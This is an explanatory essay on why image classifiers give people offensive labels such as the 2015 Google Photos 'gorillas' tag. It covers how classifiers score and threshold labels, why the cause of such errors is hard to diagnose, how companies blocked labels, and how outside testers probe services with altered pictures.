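# Why image classifiers give people offensive labels, and why the cause is hard to find

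## How an image classifier assigns a label, and where an offensive label can come from

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each of a set of labels, such as "dog", "beach" or "wedding". Photo apps use classifiers to make a collection searchable, and websites use them to produce picture descriptions for blind users. To build one, the makers gather many images with labels or captions (the training data), and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program (its parameters) until the scores roughly fit those examples. Nobody writes rules for what a dog looks like. People in the field call the trained program a model.

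Image classifiers occasionally mislabel people in offensive ways. In the best-known case, in 2015, Google Photos tagged a photograph of Black people "gorillas". Such a mistake can have several causes. People often guess that the training data held too few pictures of the people concerned, and in a given case they may well be right. Following one photograph from the camera to the tag helps show the other possible causes.

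### From pixels to a displayed tag

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, there are 150,528 numbers. These pass through a stack of layers, each made of many units called neurons. In a typical design, a neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results, and passes the total on if it is positive. Training determines these weights, along with the model's other parameters. With suitable weights, a neuron responds strongly to one pattern and weakly to most others. A feature is a pattern that the model has learned to detect and uses in its scores.

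Much of what researchers know about such features comes from InceptionV1, an older Google classifier that they have studied more thoroughly than most. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 neurons of the network's first five layers into families. The first layer mostly detects edges and contrasts of colour. The third detects lines and tiny curves, the fourth small circles, triangles and eyes, and the fifth fur, the boundaries of objects and crude small heads. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how later layers combine eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog's head, and wheels and windows into a car. The evidence for the simpler features is good. For the curve detectors, the group had seven separate arguments, one of which was that setting the weights by hand produced much the same detector.

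Other neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and it does not seem to be detecting a visual feature that cats and cars share.

The last layer turns features into scores. For each label it multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Suppose that a photograph of a person comes out with these (invented) scores for three labels:

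| Label | Score *s* | e^*s* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.44 |
| gorilla | 4.2 | 66.7 | 0.54 |
| dog | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.02 |

The right-hand column comes from the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, here 124.0:

probability of a label = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all labels

The results are positive and add up to 1, and the order of the labels stays the same. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The wrong answer in the table therefore depends on a gap of 0.2. Raising the "person" score by 0.3, to 4.3, would put "person" ahead by about 0.52 to 0.47. A turn of the head, better light, or a slightly different set of training photographs might raise the score that much. Removing "gorilla" from the label list would raise the probability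 of "person" from 0.44 to 0.95 without changing any of the model's parameters.

Softmax is meant for tasks where exactly one label is correct, but several tags can apply to one photo. In that case, according to *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, the usual choice is to apply a separate sigmoid function to each tag, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is the tag's score. A higher score for one tag then doesn't lower the results for the others, so a photo can be tagged both "person" and "gorilla". Commercial taggers do return overlapping tags. In an example from AWS's *DetectLabels*, the manual page for Amazon's tagging service, a picture of a tulip gets "flower", "plant" and "tulip", each with a confidence of about 99%.

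In the output stage, a product usually shows a label only if its score reaches a threshold. AWS sets this at 55% by default and lets customers change it or exclude labels by name. With the softmax figures above, a 55% threshold would leave the photograph untagged because "gorilla" has only 54%, while a 50% threshold would show the offensive label. The percentage is also not very reliable. Multiplying all three raw scores by four before softmax keeps their order but raises "gorilla" to 69%. The model's makers have to check on new images whether it is right 69% of the time when it reports 69% (its calibration).

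### What training rewards and ignores

Before training, the weights are random, and so are the scores. The training procedure, called gradient descent, runs a batch of images through the model and computes the loss, a number that is large when the model gave the correct labels low probabilities. It then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, moves every parameter a small step in that direction, and repeats with the next batch. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. If the correct label is "person" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. At a probability of 0.99 the loss would be about 0.01, and at 0.02 it would be about 3.9.

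That formula does not include the probabilities of the wrong labels. In the example, most of the remaining 0.56 fell on "gorilla", but the loss would still have been 0.82 if it had fallen on "dog". The gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus the true one, which gives −0.56 for "person", +0.54 for "gorilla" and +0.02 for "dog". Gradient descent moves against these numbers, so it raises the score for "person" and sharply lowers the score for "gorilla", but only because "gorilla" had the highest probability. If the probabilities of "gorilla" and "dog" were swapped, the score for "dog" would be lowered by the same amount. Standard training has no term for the difference between an insulting mistake and a silly one.

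Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making Better Mistakes* that standard accuracy figures also treat every wrong label as equally wrong, although it is worse for a self-driving car to mistake a person for a tree than a lamppost for a tree. They measured the severity of a mistake by the distance between the wrong and right labels in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of categories. Across well-known classifiers from several years, the number of mistakes had fallen sharply, but the distribution of their severity had barely changed.

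They built the tree into the loss, for instance by giving the model "soft" targets that assign some probability to near relatives of the correct label. This could make the problem of offensive labels worse. In a tree based on biology, humans are closer to gorillas than to dogs, so a soft target for "person" would give more probability to "gorilla" than to "dog". Experiments in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) showed another problem. When such losses rely heavily on the tree, they lower the average severity of mistakes largely by adding many mild ones, while the number of bad ones stays about the same.

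The label "gorilla" is so much worse than "dog" because people have a long history of dehumanising Black people by likening them to gorillas, which no tree of kinds captures. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, adopt a distinction between two sorts of harm. Allocational harm deprives people of something, such as a job, a loan or a home. Representational harm affects how people see a social group and so the group's standing in society. An image tagger can cause representational harm by stereotyping a group (tagging female doctors "nurse"), by erasing it (failing to tag people in hijabs as "person"), by treating its boundaries as fixed and visible, or by demeaning it. The gorilla tag is demeaning because of the pairing of word and photograph, neither of which would be a problem alone.

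In principle, a maker could add a penalty for that pairing to the loss, but somebody would have to think of the pairing first, and Katzman and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the problematic ones in advance. Intuition is also an unreliable way to identify them. *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (2024) criticises earlier research for treating errors as equally harmful whether or not they reinforce a stereotype, and reports that a sample of people in the United States did not commonly see a stereotype in some of the associations that had worried researchers.

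### When the user writes the label list

The classifier described so far has a fixed list of labels that its makers chose before training, and its last layer holds a set of weights for each one. OpenAI's CLIP model has no such list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. One half of CLIP turns an image into a long row of numbers, called an embedding, and the other half does the same for a piece of text. Training used batches of 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusted both halves so that each image's embedding pointed in nearly the same direction as the embedding of its own text, and in a different direction from those of the other texts in the batch. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings align. It is the cosine of the angle between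 them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user can choose any set of labels. CLIP embeds each label, usually inside a phrase such as "A photo of a dog", and measures how similar it is to the embedding of the photograph. The similarities are multiplied by a scale factor, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. This is called zero-shot classification because the model was not trained to assign those particular labels. On ImageNet, a standard image collection whose usual test has 1,000 labels, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the collection's 1.28 million labelled training images.

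The scale factor turns small differences in similarity into larger differences in score. The model learns this factor during training, up to a cap of 100. At the cap, similarities of 0.240 for "person", 0.242 for "gorilla" and 0.210 for "dog" become scores of 24.0, 24.2 and 21.0. These scores differ by the same amounts as those in the table above, so the probabilities are again 0.44, 0.54 and 0.02, and "gorilla" is the top label because its similarity is 0.002 higher than that of "person".

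Small changes in wording can change similarities by that much or more. "Crane" could mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer" a dog or an athlete. Radford and colleagues found that putting "A photo of a" in front of the label raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and that averaging over 80 phrasings added another 3.5 points. An offensive result from a zero-shot classifier may therefore be partly due to the wording chosen by whoever wrote the labels, who may never have seen the training data.

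### Where the cause can lie, and what it takes to find it

An offensive label can have its origin at any of these stages:

- The label list may contain a word that is harmless on most photographs and an insult on some.
- The training labels may be wrong or insulting to begin with.
- The training images may leave a group out, or show it mostly in one kind of scene.
- A learned feature may respond to two things that the model ought to keep apart.
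- The random starting weights, or a design choice such as the size of the model, may tip a close call.
- The output stage may show a label on too low a score, or lack a filter for it.

These causes can also act in sequence. Skewed images may produce a muddled feature, the feature may bring two labels' scores close together, the wrong label may score higher by chance, and a low threshold may allow it to be shown. A change at any one of these four steps might have prevented the label, so looking for a single cause is a little naive.

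In 2021, OpenAI reported a possible source of offensive labels, a neuron in CLIP that fires both for dark-skinned people and for gorillas. Finding the neuron does not by itself show that it produces wrong labels, or what in the training data or the way the model was built gave rise to it.

Strictly, diagnosing an error means identifying a cause and showing that changing it removes the error. Without that test, an explanation is only plausible. Programmers routinely meet this standard in ordinary software. If an invoice shows the wrong tax, a programmer can find the line of code that computes it, correct that line, and run the same invoice again to confirm that the tax is right. Somebody wrote that line for a purpose, and most of the program is unrelated to it.

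A learned classifier can have ordinary bugs in its code, but it can also give a wrong label when the code is correct. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes diagnosing and fixing model errors as a longstanding challenge. It defines a model bug broadly enough to include errors that don't come from the code, as any contamination of the learning or prediction process that causes wrong predictions or teaches the model an association that leads to them. It sorts bugs by whether the defect is in the training data, the model or the submitted image. In its example of bad training data, every bird appears against a blue sky, so a model can learn that blue sky means "bird". The sky is a spurious signal, which means that it predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it.

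Anyone with the parameters can split the gap of 0.2 between "gorilla" and "person" exactly into the contributions of the features in the last layer, but those pieces often have no clear meaning. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, that single connection amounts to 25 connections, which can't be considered individually. Heat maps, which mark the pixels to which an explanation method attributes a score, avoid this problem by referring only to the image, but they have other problems.

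A newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, is meant to separate muddled neurons into a larger number of cleaner features. It is hard to tell how well this works. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared the usual measures of whether the new features are understandable. They found that the measures do not agree with one another, or with another score that the team had checked in a user study.

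Even if investigators could read a feature perfectly, they would still have to explain why training produced it, and they couldn't find that explanation in any line of code. Even the textbook's simplest classifier, a single layer that sorts small pictures of clothes into ten types, has 7,850 parameters, each of which reflects thousands of training images. To test a suspicion about the data, an investigator has to change the data and train again. That requires access to the data, which outsiders often lack, and a lot of computing for a large model. The new run may also differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the suspicion.

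When a shift of 0.3 in one score is enough to change the label, many changes will remove the error from a particular photograph, including some that have little to do with why "gorilla" scored so high. A convincing test therefore needs many photographs and preferably several training runs, and the two conditions it compares should differ only in the suspected cause.

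## The Google Photos error of 2015

Nobody outside Google could run a test like that on the best-known offensive label, "gorillas". What the public knows about the case comes from one user's screenshots, an engineer's tweets and later essay, and a few interviews, which contain conflicting explanations of the cause.

### The first day

Google released Photos as a standalone app in May 2015. It grouped users' pictures by what they showed and let users search for pictures by typing a word. On the evening of Sunday 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in Brooklyn, was scrolling through his collection. The app had correctly identified his brother's graduation, but it had labelled a series of pictures of him and a friend at a concert "gorillas". Both of them are Black. Alciné later described the evening in an interview for WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla*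 (2015).

Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter and asked what kind of sample images Google had collected to get such a result. He added that it was happening only with his photos of the two of them together. Business Insider's *A major flaw in Google's algorithm allegedly tagged two black people's faces* (2015) reprints the exchange that followed. In less than two hours, Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social products, asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account. Alciné reported that two photos appeared under both "gorilla" and "gorillas", and Zunger passed this to the team. Zunger later said the app should no longer be making groups with that label. Searches were mostly fixed too, but they could still return photos in which the software had failed to recognise a face.

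Judging from that exception, Google's first repair probably used a second program, a face detector, to keep any picture with a face out of searches for "gorilla". Google is unlikely to have retrained the classifier in those few hours. A rule of this kind fails whenever the detector misses a face. According to The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015), Zunger said that image recognition has trouble with obscured faces and with the different contrast processing that different skin tones and lighting need. So the detector may often have missed the faces in the same photos that confused the classifier.

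Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the classifier gives the gorilla label to one photo of people in 100,000, and the detector misses 2% of faces overall. If the two failures are unrelated, the rule lets through one photo in 5 million. If the detector misses half of the faces in the photos that the classifier mislabels, the rule lets through one in 200,000, which is 25 times as many.

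Google then removed the label. WNYC reports that the fix came within 14 hours of Alciné's complaint. The Wall Street Journal called the removal temporary in a report copied in Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015). A spokeswoman said that the company was appalled and sorry. BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reported that Zunger described two longer-term projects, one on words to be careful about in photos of people and the other on better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

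### Rival explanations

*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (The New York Times, 2023) reported the accounts of two former Google employees who had worked on the technology. They said the company had not put enough photos of Black people in its training collection, so the classifier mislabeled darker-skinned people as gorillas. They also said that Google had not asked enough employees to try the feature before its release, which explains why Google didn't notice the error in time but not why the classifier made it.

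Zunger had given a different account in 2017, after leaving Google, in an essay called "Asking the Right Questions About AI". Mind Matters' *Can an Algorithm Be Racist?* summarises and quotes the essay. Zunger wrote that the app also labelled white people as animals, perhaps dogs or seals. In his view, mistaking a toddler for a seal was merely funny, but the gorilla label did far more harm because of the history behind it, which nobody had thought to teach the system. He also said the training data covered people of all races. He contrasted this with some HP webcams that had trouble tracking dark-skinned faces and whose makers, he said, had used only white faces.

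These accounts are more compatible than they seem. A collection of a million photos of people could include 20,000 of Black people and still have too few. The accounts also address partly different questions. Zunger's history explains why this mistake was so much worse than the others, but not why "gorilla" got a high score on these photographs.

The claim about dogs and seals is relevant here. If the app confused all sorts of people with all sorts of animals, the gorilla label could be one case of a general weakness, and a shortage of Black faces would be a less obvious explanation. The app made plenty of other mistakes. The Wall Street Journal's reporter noted that it took dogs for horses and clocks for hubcaps, and had labelled a picture of a friend's bloody elbow "food". But choosing between the explanations requires knowing how often the app gave animal labels to white people and to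 Black people. If the rate were one in 50,000 for both groups, a lack of Black faces in the training data would explain very little. If it were one in 50,000 for white people and one in 500 for Black people, that lack would be a good candidate, though dim photographs or a camera that exposes dark skin badly could produce the same gap. Neither Zunger nor the former employees gave any rates.

Zunger had a stake in the explanation, since he was the technical lead for Google's social products, including photos, at the time. His team looks better if everybody gets mislabelled and one of the mistakes is insulting because of history than if the team failed to collect photographs of Black people. He offered no screenshots or counts. But he didn't make the story up afterwards. According to The Guardian, he was already saying in 2015 that Google used to have a problem with people of all races getting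 the tag "dog". "Used to" leaves it unclear whether ordinary users ever saw those tags. If they didn't, that might explain why no screenshots of them became famous. His own list of fixes in 2015 also included better recognition of dark-skinned faces, which partly concedes the less flattering explanation.

The two former employees spoke anonymously, long after the event. It is hard to tell how closely they worked with the training data, or whether they had reasons to blame the people who collected it. The New York Times calls the shortage of photographs a "significant oversight" and treats it as the cause of the malfunction, but two recollections are not enough evidence for that. The shortage probably contributed, though nobody has shown that adding the photographs removes the error.

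If, as Alciné remarked, the app mislabelled only pictures of him with this one friend, dark skin alone can't explain which pictures it got wrong. The training data and the pictures themselves may both have contributed. Too few Black faces in the training data could have brought the scores for "person" and "gorilla" close together on many photographs. The concert lighting, the angle, the friend's appearance or the closeness of the two faces may then have put "gorilla" ahead in these pictures.

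Google could have investigated the cause, since it had the classifier, the training data and perhaps Alciné's photographs. It could have retrained the model with more pictures of Black people but the same total number of pictures, and counted the animal labels for each group over several runs. In the days after the incident, Google said that it was trying to figure out what had happened. It seems never to have published an answer, and without one outsiders can only list possible causes. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* lists unbalanced training data, people who used racist tropes when they labelled the images, and models that engineers had not optimised for fairness. It concludes that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit. Researchers also disagree about whether bias ever comes from data alone.

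Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped pioneer deep learning, doubted in the WNYC programme that it would be easy to teach the model Zunger's account of the history. He said people would have to tell the machine why it makes specific mistakes, and that it would need thousands or millions of examples, not two or three, to catch all the different types of error.

### Why ordinary testing misses rare errors

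Some arithmetic helps in judging the complaint about too few testers. If the app has a 1 in 100,000 chance of mislabeling each photo, independently of the others, it has a 0.99999 chance of labeling a single photo correctly. The chance that it labels *n* photos all correctly is 0.99999^*n*, which is very nearly e^(−*n*/100,000).

| Photos tested | Errors to expect | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
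| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% |

If an error affects 1 in 100,000 photos, a test of 10,000 photos will miss it about nine times out of ten. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, testers need 100,000 × ln 20 photos, or about 300,000. For any rare error, the number needed is about three divided by the error rate. This number includes only photos of the kind that can go wrong. If the error affects only pictures of Black people, and these make up 5% of the testers' collections, the testers need about 6 million photos in all.

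In practice the photos aren't independent, which makes such errors even harder to find in testing. Alciné's errors came in a series. A thousand shots of the same two people in the same light are closer to one test than to a thousand, so the number of people who take part can matter more than the number of photos. The Verge, in a 2018 article quoted by Mind Matters, put the Black share of Google's workforce at 2.5%. At that share, a trial with 500 randomly chosen employees would include about a dozen Black testers. If one Black user in 1,000 has a series of photos like Alciné's, a dozen Black testers will miss the problem about 99% of the time. Google would have needed around 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. The former employees may be right that there were too few testers, but doubling or tripling the number would hardly have helped.

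Testers who already suspect the error have a much better chance of finding it. They can collect a few thousand badly lit photographs of Black people and check for animal labels. They can also check the scores, since a photo on which "gorilla" comes a close second is a warning even though the app would display "person". Both methods require someone to think beforehand that the classifier might make this particular mistake.

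It is even harder to show by testing that a repair has worked. By 2024 users were uploading more than 6 billion photos to Google Photos every day, according to *Ask Photos*, Google's announcement of a new search feature. Finding no errors in 300,000 photos is good evidence that the error rate is below one in 100,000. But at 6 billion photos a day, a rate just under that would still allow nearly 60,000 errors a day, if every upload were of the relevant kind. To show by testing alone that the error happens less than once a day, Google would need to test about 18 billion photos without finding one. Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group who worked with the Photos team after the incident, told the New York Times that with billions of users, even a glitch that happens to one person in a billion will surface.

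### A block in place of a corrected model

Google stopped the app from displaying the word "gorilla" at all, and kept it blocked. This made the error rate for that word zero, so nobody had to measure it. For *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), Wired tested the app with 40,000 images. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing, though the app did find baboons and orangutans. Cloud Vision, the labelling service that Google sells to developers and that outsiders have since tested with altered pictures, still recognised gorillas.

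In 2023 the New York Times put together 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects and compared four companies' apps:

| App | Result |
|---|---|
| Google Photos | Found cats, kangaroos and most other animals, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys |
| Apple Photos | Much the same, except that "gorilla" found a picture with the word in it, such as a roll of Gorilla Tape |
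| Microsoft OneDrive | Found nothing for any animal |
| Amazon Photos | Found something for every animal, but a search for gorillas brought up all sorts of primates |

Microsoft's tool failed on every animal, as a weak search tool would. Google's failed on monkeys and apes but not on lemurs, which are also primates but more distantly related to humans. Google Lens, a tool for searching the web with a picture, also didn't name a gorilla, but its "visual matches" included photographs of other gorillas. A model that couldn't tell gorillas from other things would have had trouble finding those. Michael Marconi, a Google spokesman, confirmed that the company had stopped its photo app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape.

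The block had apparently grown since 2018, because searches for baboons and orangutans now failed as well. The newspaper used only 44 images, so it can't have had many of each species, and one failed search for a baboon would mean little by itself. But Marconi's statement makes it likely that Google had widened the block. One would expect a company that had corrected its model and wanted to restore the labels to narrow the block instead.

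It is unclear whether the underlying model improved. Marconi said that Google had worked with experts and diversified its image collections. Collecting such images can itself go wrong. In 2019, contractors whom Google had hired to gather face scans of people with dark skin reportedly targeted homeless people and students. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, guessed that Google and Apple might by now be able to distinguish primates from humans but were avoiding the risk to their reputations. He may well be right, but outsiders can't check while the block is in place, because a search would return an empty page whether the model was perfect or unchanged since 2015. The results from Cloud Vision and Lens don't settle the question either. They show that Google's software could recognise a gorilla in a picture of one, but not that it had stopped finding gorillas in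 pictures of people, as it did in 2015 with a picture of two people.

Marconi said Google blocked the labels because their benefit does not outweigh the risk of harm. Mitchell also defended the removal. She weighed how often somebody needs to label a gorilla against the harm of perpetuating a stereotype, and favoured removing the label "at least for a while". This is a strong argument for a photo album, since few people search for gorillas and those who do can scroll through their photos instead. Ordóñez asked how anyone could trust the same kind of software in other settings if the companies can't solve this problem. A self-driving car has to detect whether the thing in front of it is a person, and deleting an embarrassing label would not help with that. So the block can be the right decision for the product without solving the technical problem. When Alciné heard about the block, he said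 he would never have faith in this kind of AI again.

Apple declined to comment, so the evidence about its app is indirect. The search for "gorilla" found Gorilla Tape, which means the search box accepted the word. If Apple blocked anything, it must therefore have blocked the label that its classifier assigns to pictures, and not the reading of printed text. An iPhone user's post on Apple's support forum, *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), also suggests this. The user's search for "monkey" returned nothing, but "animals" returned all the animals, including monkeys. The classifier evidently recognized the monkeys as animals, and probably as monkeys.

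The 2023 test seems to be the latest published one for apes, and what has happened since is unclear. Google has added Ask Photos, which uses its Gemini model to answer questions about a user's collection. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints about its accuracy, including that it has trouble finding a monkey at the zoo. The old block might explain this, but so might general unreliability. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes a bird photographer with over 50,000 photos and videos who used to find kookaburras by typing the word and now gets no results, and Google has no obvious reason to block kookaburras. Separating the two explanations would require searching for several apes and several other animals in a collection that contains them all, with Ask Photos switched on and off.

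Google Photos does seem to block some other words. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* reported a user's finding that "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" returned nothing in either Ask Photos or the older search, while "hemp" brought up the pictures. The software had clearly recognised the plant, so the block probably applies to the typed query, whereas Apple's seems to apply to the label.

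### Flickr, Nest, Facebook and Apple

Other companies have had similar errors, and what they did about them looks familiar.

| Product | What the company switched off | What it said about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos, 2015 | The gorilla label, and later all labels for monkeys and apes | An engineer mentioned obscured faces, skin tones and lighting |
| Flickr, 2015 | Apparently the tag "ape" | Only that there will be mistakes |
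| Nest camera, some years later | Unknown; Google made a fix before release | Nothing in public |
| Facebook, 2021 | The whole topic recommendation feature | That it was investigating |

Flickr, a photo-sharing site then owned by Yahoo, introduced automatic tags in May 2015, a few weeks before Alciné's tweets. It tagged a black-and-white portrait of a Black man called William, by the photographer Corey Deshon, with "ape" and "animal". A picture of a white woman in face paint got the same tags. Two pictures are too few to rule out an effect of skin colour, though CNNMoney (2015) concluded that the software did not appear to be taking it into consideration. Skin colour affects the pixels, which are the only information the classifier has about a person. The face paint may have caused the error in the woman's picture, while the error in William's portrait may have had a quite different cause.

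Flickr soon removed "ape" from both portraits, and probably from its vocabulary, but "animal" at first stayed on both. When a tagger scores each tag separately, deleting one insulting label does nothing about a second. The site also tagged photographs of concentration camps "sport" and "jungle gym". Perhaps the fences and frames looked like playground equipment, though Flickr never explained the tags. A lack of dark-skinned faces in the training data can't explain them, and they offend only people who know what the place was, which supports Zunger's point about history. Flickr told its users that the algorithm learns from each wrong tag they delete. This is a poor remedy for a rare and insulting error, because somebody has to see the insult before the correction can begin.

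The Nest case comes from a single unnamed person who worked at Google at the time and spoke to the New York Times. A Nest home-security camera used AI to decide whether a person on the property was familiar. In internal testing it mistook some Black people for animals, and Google rushed to fix the error before any customer had the product. If the account is accurate, testing can catch such errors, at least when they are common enough or the testers know what to look for. It also means that whatever Google learned from the 2015 Photos error did not prevent a similar one years later. The camera may have used a different model and different data, so this doesn't prove that Google had left the original cause in place.

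In June 2020 the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, uploaded a video to Facebook of a white man apparently calling the police about a group of Black men, followed by footage of officers arresting a Black tenant at his own home. In September 2021 a viewer saw a prompt under it that offered more videos about "Primates", and Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, posted a screenshot. Facebook called the prompt an unacceptable error and, according to NPR's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021), disabled the feature and said that it was looking into the cause. Associated Press' *Facebook Apologizes for 'Primates' Label on Video of Black Men* (2021) adds only that the company admitted its AI was not perfect and had more progress to make. Facebook seems never to have published what it found. It isn't clear that the images caused the error, since a recommendation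 system can also draw on titles, comments and what other viewers watched next. Humans are primates, so a check that tested only whether a label was true would not have caught the error.

In the most recent case, described in PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), Apple's Photos app confused the writer's grandmother, who was born in Ghana, with his wife's dog. He attributes the error to the trouble such systems have with Black people. He may be right, but Zunger claimed that people of every race used to be mislabeled as dogs, and one family's album isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations. Blocking the words for monkeys and apes, as Apple appears to have done, doesn't prevent this mistake.

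## Tests that alter the picture

The PetaPixel writer whose phone labeled one picture of his grandmother "dog" could not look at Apple's model or its training data, but he had the photograph. He could have lightened one copy, cropped another and blurred the background of a third, then searched for "dog" again to see which change removed the label.

Anyone who can submit pictures can run this experiment, and it works best with a service that returns scores. The tester subtracts a label's score on the original from its score on the altered copy and averages the differences over many pictures. If the edit changed only the intended feature, the average estimates how much that change affects the label's score.

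### The thermometer and the gun

In the spring of 2020, hand-held thermometers, which look a little like pistols, became a common sight at railway stations and airports. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated systems, tried two photographs of people holding them on Google Cloud Vision. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, the service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". These were different photographs, so many things besides skin could have caused the difference. A follow-up test on 3 April used a single photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. The service labelled it "gun". When the hand had a salmon-coloured overlay, the label was "monocular". (A later AlgorithmWatch article gives the label as "tool". The service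 returns several labels per picture, so both may be right.)

The label "monocular" was also wrong. The service failed to recognise the thermometer in both versions, probably because its training data contained very few thermometers of that kind. The overlay changed which wrong label the service gave.

Tracy Frey, a director at Google, called the result unacceptable and apologised. She said Google had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and had found no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone. Like the people who explained the gorilla label, she gave no rates, so the mistake could still have been far more common in images of dark-skinned hands.

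AlgorithmWatch's explanation was that dark-skinned people probably appeared more often in violent scenes in the training data. This is a reasonable guess, but the overlay test can't confirm it. The result would be the same if the classifier had learned that pistols have dark grips, and a dark hand around a thermometer looked like a grip.

The overlay also changed more than the lightness of the skin. A flat layer of salmon changes the hue, hides creases and fingernails, alters the contrast between hand and thermometer, and may leave an unnaturally sharp outline. Any of these might affect the scores. Google's service was sensitive even to changes that have nothing to do with people. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) tested street photographs rotated in steps of 3 degrees. The service returned fewer high-confidence labels after small rotations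 and lost most of them after large ones.

If rotating an image can remove a label, perhaps any overlay can too. A better test would put several colours on the same hand, including green, blue and a dark brown close to the original skin. If they all removed the label "gun", the lightness of the salmon overlay would be a poor explanation for its effect. The test should also include darkening a light-skinned hand to see whether "gun" appears.

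One pair of pictures shows that the label can change, but gives little evidence of how often it does or in which direction. If skin colour made no difference and the label sometimes flipped at random, the darker version would be the one labelled "gun" in about half of the pairs where only one version gets that label. A single such pair always points one way or the other. Six such pairs would all point the same way with a probability of 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%, which is below the conventional 5% threshold. Six is therefore the minimum needed to meet that threshold, and only if the tester chose the photographs beforehand. Someone who tries fifty pictures and posts the most striking one has shown much less, and when a picture goes viral it is hard to know how many unremarkable results were left out.

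Agathe Balayn, a doctoral student at Delft working on bias in automated systems, tried several images and thought the system might be inaccurate without being statistically biased. She added that nobody could call it biased without more rigorous testing. I think she interpreted the thermometer pictures correctly, though a larger test might still have found a bias.

Outsiders can test on a much larger scale. *Beyond Algorithmic Bias* (2021) describes 48,200 queries to Google's search by image, which produced 17,944 different answers, among them "Italian actors over 50" and "happy african with laptop". The researchers did not alter the portraits, so they could see which labels people got but not what in the picture produced them. An overlay test of that size could have measured how often changing the skin colour adds or removes the label "gun".

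Google responded by adjusting the confidence scores for firearms. AlgorithmWatch later wrote that the service now displays "gun" only at a high level of certainty, which amounts to a higher threshold. To illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers, suppose that the "gun" scores of harmless objects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the average is 0.3 for objects in light hands and 0.4 for objects in dark hands.

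| Threshold | Light hands labelled "gun" | Dark hands labelled "gun" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7 |
| 0.7 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 |

The higher threshold makes the mistake more than a hundred times rarer for dark hands, but the ratio between the groups' error rates grows from 7 to 43. The classifier also misses some real guns at this threshold, which hardly matters in a photo tagger. But Deborah Raji, a computer vision specialist then at New York University's AI Now Institute, told AlgorithmWatch that American schools, concert halls and supermarkets use weapon-recognition tools, which could easily have the same biases. In a school, people may die if the tool misses a gun, so the operator can't simply raise the threshold until the false alarms stop.

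### "Animal" and "mammal"

AlgorithmWatch returned to the subject in its article on Apple and Google. The article gives days in May but no year, which was almost certainly 2021 because the article refers back to 2020 and compares seven years of workforce figures, which both companies first published in 2014. Roy A., a Berlin lawyer who campaigns against discrimination, had found pictures of Black people under "Animal" on his iPhone 8. AlgorithmWatch slightly modified a copy of one image to give the characters lighter skin. Apple's software put both versions under "People" but only the darker one under "Animal". Google Cloud Vision gave both versions labels such as "Human Body" but labelled only the darker one "Mammal".

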